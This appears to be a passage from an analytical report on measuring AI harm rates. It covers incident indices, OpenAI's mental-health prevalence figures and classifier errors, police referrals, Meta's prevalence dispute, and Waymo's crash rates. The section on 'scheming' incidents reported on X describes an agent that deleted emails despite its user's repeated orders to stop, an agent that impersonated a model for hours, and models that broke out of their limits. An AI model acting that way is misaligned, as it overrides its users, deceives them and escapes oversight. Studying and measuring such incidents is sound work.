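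For some other harms, the researchers decline to name a trend. Verizon's records show that data breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody knows how many of the attacks used AI. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but there is no count of how many people received a deepfake scam. The researchers label both cases "unclassifiable", which is more useful than a trend based on a guess about exposure.

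### An index built for insurers

Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven for their July 2026 report on insuring AI agents. Their analysis compares an index of incidents with an index of use from 2023 to 2025, dividing each series by its 2023 value where one exists. It was produced by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in showing that insurers can cover AI.

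The incident index averages four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's disclosures, which combine notices and moderation actions under EU law with reports of suspected child abuse material
- Anthropic's disclosures, which combine banned accounts with the same kind of child-protection reports
- lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, of which 173 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant cases

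The usage index averages five series, including ChatGPT's users and messages. Companies' spending on access to models counts twice, to balance the series that mostly reflect consumers. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.26 times. The ratio of incidents to use had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 level (3.77 ÷ 19.26).

Trout and colleagues tested this result by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions, and when any single series was left out, it ended at between 11% and 31% of its 2023 value. It rose sharply in the version that dropped both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' disclosures to represent incidents. The researchers attribute this rise partly to missing data for 2023. Even so, the fall over the full period depends on news reports and court filings, and the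 share of incidents that appear in them may well have changed.

Leaving out individual data series shows whether any one of them drives the result, but it cannot reveal a bias that several share. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI has become routine. If the share of incidents that get reported had dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level, that would account for the whole fall in incidents relative to use. Such a drop would be large for two years, but it is not absurd for the AI Incident Database. The incidents it recorded roughly doubled while companies' spending on models grew 25-fold, and the hundred or so people who submit most of its reports could hardly have read 25 times as much news.

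The companies' disclosures, by contrast, can overstate harm. A company that invests in detecting misuse will ban more accounts, even if misuse hasn't increased, and many of its actions prevent harm. A policy change can also account for most of the count. In 2024, over 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative were removals of shared chat links after it abandoned a feature. Trout and colleagues left these removals out.

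The main index falls by more than half in an average year, but the report's only comparison that takes both incidents and use from the same company shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell to 87.5% of its 2024 level. Better detection may explain some of the difference, since it would have raised the number of actions per message.

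The size of the fall depends on what counts as use. Leaving out ChatGPT's users raises the estimated growth in use from 19-fold to 34-fold. Newer models also process far more text to answer the same question, and Google's figures include AI answers that appear automatically in search results. If use had grown sixfold, as the number of weekly ChatGPT users did between January 2024 and December 2025, the ratio would have fallen to 63% of its starting value instead of 20%.

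Trout and colleagues describe their finding as "directional but not definitive". They point out that three yearly figures cannot establish a statistical trend, and that the incident index mixes real harm with attempted misuse and unproven allegations. Incidents as they define them probably grew more slowly than use, but the 80% figure should not be used in any calculation of risk.

### Posts on X about scheming AI

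In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for harms that seldom make the news. Researchers say an AI system is scheming when it covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its users or developers, but the study also includes behaviour that is only covert or only contrary to instructions. In one incident, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an agent could not start the model its user had asked for and pretended to be that model for seven hours.

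The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X, dated between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, that mentioned AI along with words suggesting deception or shock. Each post had to contain an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored these from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. After merging duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents in the posts that scored at least 5.

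| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts expressing a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The share of screened posts on X that described a credible incident nearly tripled, from 0.21% to 0.61%. If people had only become more willing to complain about AI, the share should have stayed about the same. This comparison accounts for growth in general discussion of the subject, but not for people learning to post better evidence, such as a full screenshot instead of a vague complaint. Better evidence would raise the number of credible incidents even if AI systems behaved no worse.

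The 4.9-fold figure for growth in reported incidents over five months does not account for growth in use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that measuring a tendency to scheme would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. During those five months, developers released several models designed to act on their own, as well as OpenClaw, a free framework for building AI agents. If the 1.7-fold growth in posts measures growth in attention, a 2.9-fold growth in the use of agents would explain the rest (1.7 × 2.9 = 4.9). An expert quoted by Common Dreams expected marketing to lead more people to use AI for riskier tasks, which would also produce more incidents without any change in the models.

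Growth in the use of agents could even explain the rising share of credible posts. Suppose that 2% of posts about agents describe a credible incident in every month, and that posts about ordinary chatbots never do. If the number of posts about agents grows from 3,000 in the first month to 16,000 in the last, the number of credible incidents grows more than fivefold, from 60 to 320, although agents behave exactly as before.

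The count also depends heavily on the scoring. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that ratings by language models can cluster in a narrow part of the scale. But in a trial on 52 posts, Claude agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. The same model scored every post, so if it was consistently too strict or too lenient, that would have little effect on the trend.

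Bordoloi (2026), in *Research finds AI 'scheming' is increasing*, objects that the study's 698 incidents are only about 0.4% of its 183,420 posts, and concludes that AI shows no scheming in the other 99.6% of cases. But the posts are mostly complaints that passed a filter, so the percentage does not measure how often AI schemes in ordinary use. Bordoloi is right that the sample favours strange and alarming behaviour, and suggests studying a random sample of chats from about 100 users instead. That would remove the selection, but 100 users are far too few to measure a rare event. By the rule of three, finding no incidents among them would show only that fewer than about 3% of users experience one.

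Bordoloi also argues that "scheming" implies an intention that language models don't have, and that an agent may delete files because it misunderstood an instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the line between failing to follow instructions and pursuing a different goal is blurred. The dispute affects what people can infer from the incidents about future AI systems more than it affects the count, since the user has lost the files either way.

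Later figures do not show a steady rise. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, which also collects reports from X, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's total. If the Observatory defines incidents as the earlier study did, July's total was close to the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March, and June's was little more than half that. Publicity may have contributed to the jump. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes several cases, made public within a few weeks of each other, in which AI models broke out of their limits and acted against real systems. It is unclear how much of this news came early enough to affect July's count.

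The reports also add to other counts, as when the OECD's monitor logged a news article about the July total as a separate incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Developers would have to disclose how much people use AI agents before any of these counts could be turned into a rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest using companies' internal monitoring to establish how often particular behaviours occur.

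## Rates that companies measure from their own traffic

Companies that run chatbots have the conversations, so they don't have to wait for a journalist or lawyer to find a case. They can run software over millions of messages to estimate how often something happens. These traffic measurements avoid most of the filtering that keeps cases out of public reports, and they include the total needed to calculate a rate. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, which describes that month's update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.

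### What OpenAI disclosed

The post covers possible psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts or plans, and unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot. An "undesired" reply is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines for such conversations.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
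| Fall in undesired replies in real traffic, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Replies that passed OpenAI's offline tests, before and after the update | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The shares of messages are three to seven times lower than those of users, mostly because a person in crisis also sends ordinary messages. For suicide, the definitions also differ. The share of users covers "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

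ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% was about 560,000. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology, objected in a BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline that even 0.07% of so many users "can be quite a few people". OpenAI told the BBC it agreed that the number was meaningful.

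Adding the categories together would overcount people, because OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* opens by saying that "millions of people" send messages each week that suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Each group has 1.2 million people, so together they include more than two million people only if less than a third of each group is also in the other.

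OpenAI reported how much the rate of undesired replies in real traffic fell, but not the rate itself. A 65% fall could take the rate from 20% of relevant conversations to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million users each had one such conversation a week, there would still be 84,000 undesired replies a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

The offline tests give absolute levels, but only for deliberately difficult conversations, not for average traffic. A score also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Two months later, an August version of GPT-5 passed only 27% of new tests on psychosis and mania.

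OpenAI also runs a broader set of safety tests, in which language models grade the replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. On the test for users who express an intent to harm themselves, the August and October versions both scored 0.893 out of 1. The improvement from 77% to 91% came from a different test, so the two results do not conflict, but each on its own would give a reader a different impression of the update.

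The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, lost some of the gains measured in October. According to figures OpenAI published with the model, its failure rate was 11.7% on the mental health test, up from 5.6% for the October version, and 5.5% on the emotional reliance test, up from 1.4%. OpenAI says that these tests, too, use challenging examples from real traffic.

### How far the clinicians agreed

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones. When two of them rated the same reply, they agreed on whether it was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. The strength of that agreement depends on how often they would agree by chance. If half of the replies were undesirable, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If only a fifth were undesirable, they would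 agree by chance 68% of the time, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

Random disagreement of this kind tends to make an improvement look smaller. Suppose the true share of undesirable replies falls from 40% to 10%, and each clinician independently misjudges 15% of replies. Two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time, in line with OpenAI's figure. They would rate 43% of the old model's replies and 22% of the new model's as undesirable, so the measured fall would be 49% when the true fall was 75%.

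Errors that the clinicians share are more serious, because they do not show up as disagreement. If the clinicians all preferred replies that recommend a helpline, and OpenAI trained the model to recommend one, the ratings would improve whether or not users benefited.

### Distress, bad replies and harm

OpenAI estimated how many users were in distress and reported a percentage change in the number of bad replies they received, but it published nothing about the harm that followed. Arguments about OpenAI's figures often confuse these three things.

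The 0.15% is the share of users at risk, not an incident rate. Many of these people would have had suicidal thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful. They belong in the denominator of an incident rate, which is how Mengesha and colleagues used the figure. A rise in this share could mean that ChatGPT was making people ill, or that more people in crisis trusted it enough to talk to it.

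A fall in bad replies does not guarantee an equal fall in harm. Suppose users in crisis get 60,000 undesired replies a week. In 50,000, the chatbot fails to mention a helpline, and in 10,000 it encourages the user's plan. An update that eliminated 39,000 of the milder failures would reduce undesired replies by 65% and leave every dangerous reply in place. Both kinds of reply could fail OpenAI's criterion, which is full compliance with its guidelines, and the published percentages do not separate them.

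For harm itself, the public has to rely on allegations. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports an NPR count of more than 30 lawsuits filed against AI companies by early September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. The count excludes the new group of suits that the article covers. The suits span several years, so dividing their number by OpenAI's 1.2 million users in a single week would not give a valid rate.

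### Classifier errors and rare conditions

No company can have people read billions of messages, so it uses a classifier, which is software that sorts conversations into those that show a condition and those that do not. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone. The share of users it flags is

apparent prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

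The second term matters most when a condition is rare, because nearly all users don't have it and could be flagged by mistake. Suppose 0.15% of 800 million users have suicidal plans and the classifier detects 90% of them.

| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Apparent prevalence | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.08 million | 0.80 million | 0.23% | 57% |
| 99.5% | 1.08 million | 3.99 million | 0.63% | 21% |

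A classifier that correctly classifies 99.5% of healthy users would thus overstate the problem fourfold. False alarms also build up over a week. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, independently each time, someone who sends 26 messages a week (roughly the average in July 2025) has a 0.26% chance of at least one false flag, which is higher than the 0.15% OpenAI reported.

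If both error rates are known, an analyst can solve the equation for the true prevalence:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first row of the table, this gives (0.0023485 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899, or 0.15%, as it should. But OpenAI's post gives neither error rate. It mentions the problem in a footnote, which compares the task to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false alarms as the price of catching enough real cases. It also leaves open whether the 0.15% is the raw share of flagged users or an estimate that OpenAI had already corrected. If it is the raw share, the true figure could be any of these:

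| Sensitivity | Specificity | True prevalence if the classifier flags 0.15% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.30% |
| 90% | 100% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 99.5% | Negative, so these error rates are impossible |

The last row shows that specificity would have to be at least 99.85%, because at any lower value false alarms alone would exceed 0.15%. Within the possible range, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity changes the estimate threefold. Few tests of a classifier are large enough to measure specificity that precisely. By the rule of three, showing that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of users would require testing it on about 30,000 users without the condition and getting no false alarms.

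The same correction applies to bad replies, since another classifier or a language model usually has to find those too. Errors in flagging users also affect the measured failure rate. If half of the flagged users were never in distress, the chatbot's replies to them would probably look fine, and the measured rate would be lower than the true rate for the people who needed help.

### The dispute over figures over time

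Steven Adler led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024. Raicu recounts in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Adler had already warned that AI companies tend to publish material that makes them look in control of the problem. In a *New York Times* article the day after OpenAI's disclosure, he called for figures over time so that outsiders could see whether the problem was getting better or worse, which a single week's 0.15% can't show.

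OpenAI warns that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones" because its definitions, its tools and its users' behaviour all change. If the specificity of the classifier in the example slipped from 99.9% to 99.8%, the apparent prevalence would rise from 0.23% to 0.33% with no change in anyone's mental health. False alarms can also hide a real change. With a specificity of 99.5%, a doubling of true prevalence from 0.15% to 0.30% would raise the apparent figure by only about a fifth, from 0.63% to 0.77%.

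A company that replaces its classifier should keep publishing its incident rate, with more detail than the headline number. It can run the old and new versions side by side for a month and report both results. It can also keep a random sample of past conversations, with suitable privacy protection, and score them again with the new classifier. If a change in the rate appears with both classifiers, the switch is unlikely to have caused it.

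OpenAI might be able to reconstruct some earlier figures, because its safety tools could recognise at least some of the behaviour. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed, with permission, more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who spent almost a month in May 2025 believing that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. Yet OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening", according to a *New York Times* investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

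A count of user complaints might also have missed Brooks's case if it included only those the company had recognised as safety reports. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff to report serious psychological harm. They replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him, and later with a general message about chatbot errors.

OpenAI's next major post on the subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), contained no new prevalence figure. It described a system that carries short notes about earlier warning signs from one conversation to another. In OpenAI's internal tests, safe replies increased by 16% to 52%, depending on the kind of case. Those tests used conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, so they cannot show whether distress or bad replies became more common among real users after October 2025.

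### Police referrals and human review

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI stated that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of the users or conversations the referrals came from.

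Readers who divide 200 referrals by about a billion weekly users will get one for every five million, a rate that mostly measures OpenAI's decisions. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation, and a smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It applies this test flexibly, since a user may not mention a target, a method or a time.

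The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how much an incident count depends on the threshold for inclusion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged and banned the suspect's account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack, but did not contact the police. About a dozen employees had discussed contacting them, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The account would therefore appear in a count of bans for that month but not in a count of referrals to police.

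A referral also doesn't prove that there was a plot. One of the two news reports that OpenAI cited to support its claim was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He was released with an electronic tag after 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but a count of referrals would include it even if it had not.

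The number of referrals also depends on how many conversations reviewers have time to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Suppose software flags 100,000 conversations in a quarter and 1,000 of them contain real threats. If reviewers have time to read 20,000, chosen at random, they will find about 200 threats. If flags and threats both double but the team stays the same size, they will still find about 200. Sorting the flags by urgency would help, but the number of referrals could still stay level while the danger grew.

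Parental alerts depend on a similar process, in which OpenAI may notify parents if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that such alerts had failed. A low number of alerts could therefore mean that few teenagers are in distress, that the software misses those who are, or that their cases get stuck in review.

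OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, whereas OpenAI chooses when to refer a threat of violence. OpenAI notes that it may submit several reports for the same user or the same piece of content, so the number of reports doesn't show how many offenders there were.

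OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the reports will include "relevant data" on violence prevention and how well its safeguards work, but it has not committed to any particular measure. If the first report repeats the referral count without giving the number of flags and how many of them staff reviewed, readers will be no better able to interpret that count.

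### Meta's accurate but misleading prevalence

Social media companies have published traffic measurements for much longer than AI companies, and US states have gone to court over Meta's. Meta regularly estimates what share of all views go to posts that break its rules. For the third quarter of 2021, it estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram.

That same year, Meta asked Instagram users about their experiences in an internal survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. More than a quarter said they had witnessed bullying in the previous seven days. About one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in that week. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to the company as a consultant, described the survey to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023.

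A month earlier, 33 states had sued Meta. They argued that the published prevalence misled the public by making harmful experiences seem rare, when the company's own survey had found that they were common. Meta replied that prevalence covers posts that break its rules, while the survey covers what users perceive, and that it had used such surveys to design new protections.

Meta is right that the figures need not conflict. If 0.055% of views show bullying and these views are spread evenly, the chance that a user sees at least one case among n views is 1 − (1 − 0.00055)^n. This chance reaches 28% at about 600 views a week, or fewer than 90 a day. Users probably also call some posts bullying that Meta's rules allow, which would widen the gap.

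But the same calculation also supports the states' argument. A parent who wants to know how likely a child is to see bullying needs a rate per user, and the rate per view is hundreds of times smaller. Meta had the per-user rate but did not include it in its regular reports. OpenAI did better on this point in October 2025, when it published shares of users as well as shares of messages.

In October 2024 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, allowed much of the states' case to proceed. New Mexico had sued separately, and in March 2026 a jury there found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. That verdict concerned Meta's conduct and safety claims more broadly, so it does not establish that a prevalence figure is deceptive merely because it counts views.

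### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor could settle many of these questions without publishing anyone's conversations. The table compares the records an auditor would need with what OpenAI has released.

| Question | Records needed | What OpenAI has released |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as distress or a bad reply? | Full labelling guides, borderline examples and the date of every change | Short descriptions |
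| How often is the classifier wrong? | Random samples of flagged and unflagged users, labelled by clinicians | No error rates |
| How often does the chatbot reply badly? | Numbers of relevant conversations and bad replies in real traffic, by severity | Percentage falls |
| Is the problem growing? | Results from old and new classifiers on the same conversations | A warning about comparisons |
| Do reviewers keep up? | Numbers of flags, reviews and referrals, with waiting times and outcomes | One quarter's referrals |
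| Do users come to harm? | Follow-up after the conversation | Nothing comparable |

Estimating how many cases a classifier misses takes much more labelling than estimating how many it catches. Suppose that a classifier flags 0.5% of users, that 0.15% of users are in crisis, and that it catches 90% of them. Labelling 1,000 flagged users would show that about 27% of the flags are correct, which means that correctly flagged users make up 0.135% of all users, give or take 0.014 percentage points. But only about one in 6,600 unflagged users is a missed case. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain 1.5 missed cases on average, and would contain none 22% of the time.

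In a sample of 100,000 unflagged users, the auditor would expect to find about 15 missed cases, enough to estimate the total to within a factor of about two. The auditor could review fewer users by sampling more heavily from those the classifier almost flagged, and then weighting the results to match the whole population. The sample would still need to include some users with low scores, because a classifier trained mainly on English might give a low score to a Portuguese speaker in crisis. Breaking down the results by language and age would reveal such gaps if the samples were large enough.

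The auditor should draw the samples and fix the definitions before seeing the results. Otherwise the company could leave out long conversations, where its safeguards may be weakest, or choose an unusually good week. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations on a set of difficult cases it had created itself. An auditor's sample of real traffic could show whether that figure holds for users like Brooks.

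Privacy is an obstacle, since the relevant conversations are among users' most intimate. OpenAI's reviewers already read some of them in secure systems with limited access, and auditors could work under the same conditions and record only totals. Regulators may also be able to demand records. Several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety by June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026).

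Even full access to the logs would not show what happened to users afterwards. Someone who stops writing after a suicidal conversation may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. Researchers could find out only by contacting users or, with legal permission, matching accounts to health and death records.

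## Crash rates of driverless cars

A car crash is much easier to count than harm from a conversation. A driverless car's sensors record the impact, federal rules require the company to report it, and the distance driven is a natural measure of exposure. People drive in the same cities, so their crash rates provide a benchmark. If incident rates can show that any AI product is safe, they should be able to show it for driverless cars.

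Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, but no national rule makes companies disclose how far their driverless cars travel. Waymo is the only large American operator that publishes enough data for this. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage, so Waymo's results may not be typical of the industry.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compares Waymo's cars with human drivers. The paper starts from crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, when they had to report almost any physical contact. People usually have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. The researchers therefore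 had to find the driverless crashes that would have reached police records if a person had been driving.

| What remained after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| Records filed with NHTSA | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving a Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving a Waymo with no human driver | 64 |

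Duplicates were the largest group of reports removed. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, both had to file a report on every Cruise crash. The researchers then read the account of each incident and excluded those on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two accounts were too incomplete to judge.

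For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Repair costs would have been an unfair test because a light bump can destroy a sensor worth thousands of dollars. At least two of the researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, which together made up 22% of the 736.

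Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in this period, so 64 crashes give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. People driving in the same urban areas had about 901,500 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Both rates exclude freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

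### Which contacts count as crashes

The result depends on excluding minor contacts. Driverless Waymos accounted for 372 of the 736 crashes, and dividing all 372 by the same mileage would give Waymo a higher crash rate than human drivers.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Human rate used | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the researchers were sure about | 25 | 0.50 | 4.06 | 88% lower |
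| Those plus the "maybe" cases | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Every crash filed | 372 | 7.45 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| Every crash filed, with the human rate doubled for unreported crashes | 372 | 7.45 | 8.12 | 8% lower |

The comparison that puts Waymo's crash rate 83% above that of human drivers is the least fair of these, because it counts every collision involving a Waymo, however minor, but only the human crashes that were reported to the police. According to Waymo, 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects changed the speed of either vehicle by less than one mile per hour.

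The last row corrects the human crash rate instead. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that people failed to report over half of all US crashes in 2019. If exactly half went unreported, the true human rate would be twice the recorded one. Comparing Waymo with that doubled rate assumes that unreported human crashes are as minor as the contacts Waymo reports, and nobody knows whether they are. An analyst also has to choose one of the two corrections, because discarding Waymo's minor contacts and doubling the human rate would correct for the same problem twice. Using both would put Waymo's crash rate 84% below the human rate.

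The coding is subjective, but only a large error would reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes. Their count would reach that number only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded.

Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the filings, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. Applied to the 372 driverless Waymo crashes, these shares give about 83 with police involvement, more than the 64 in their estimate, because there were so many "no" cases. This suggests that their estimate isn't conservative, although they think the check shows that it is. Using 83 crashes, Waymo's rate would be 1.65 per million miles, or 59% below the human rate. But 83 is probably too high, because police can attend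 a crash without filing a report.

Mismatched definitions can make a company look worse as well as better. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. It compared this with one crash every 500,000 miles for the average American driver and concluded that Tesla's fleet crashed about eight times as often.

The benchmark of 500,000 miles is close to the country's annual mileage divided by its number of police-reported crashes. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and Tesla's count is of its own crashed vehicles. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or about one crashed vehicle every 300,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 2.6 crashed vehicles in 800,000 miles, rather than 1.6. The ratio of Tesla's count to the human one falls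 from more than eight to about five.

Tesla's crash rate would fall much further if only 22% of its 14 crashes, or about three, were police-reportable, as in the IIHS sample. That share is probably too low for Tesla, because its service began in June 2025, just as NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the slightest contacts. Tesla also redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders cannot sort the crashes as the IIHS researchers did.

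### Four cities

Waymo's advantage varied widely between cities when the researchers counted all police-reportable crashes, and much less when they counted only those with injuries.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
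| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 77% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | No Waymo injury crashes |

The Austin result provides almost no information about Waymo's crash rate. With two crashes in 555,000 miles, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

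San Francisco's 25 crashes are enough for a rough estimate, so its smaller advantage needs a different explanation. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistencies in what police record. About 53% of the recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Either San Francisco's crashes are unusually harmful or, more plausibly, many minor ones go unrecorded. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold than California ($300 compared with $1,000), which adds minor crashes to the human total in Phoenix.

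The mileage of human drivers is also uncertain because it comes from government estimates. Between 2023 and 2024, the estimate for the San Francisco area rose by 29% while the number of crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in the state's reporting. If human mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's 2024 crash rate in San Francisco would have been 46% below the human rate instead of 31%.

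The combined figure of 68% also compares human and Waymo miles from different mixes of cities. Los Angeles accounted for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and the advantage from 68% to 67%, so the mismatch has little effect here.

### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo (2026) published larger reductions in September, based on 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 in five urban areas.

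| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts every crash in which a driverless car of its own was hit or hit something and any person involved reported an injury, regardless of fault. It includes minor injuries that a person might never have mentioned to the police, and corrects the human benchmark instead. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by the share that is reported:

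corrected human rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32) = reported rate × 1.47

Without this correction, the benchmark would be 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo accepts that local reporting may differ. The estimate for crashes that only damage property is even less certain. Waymo's page puts the unreported share at 60% in one place, which would multiply the human rate by 2.5, and at 69.7% in another, which would multiply it by 3.3.

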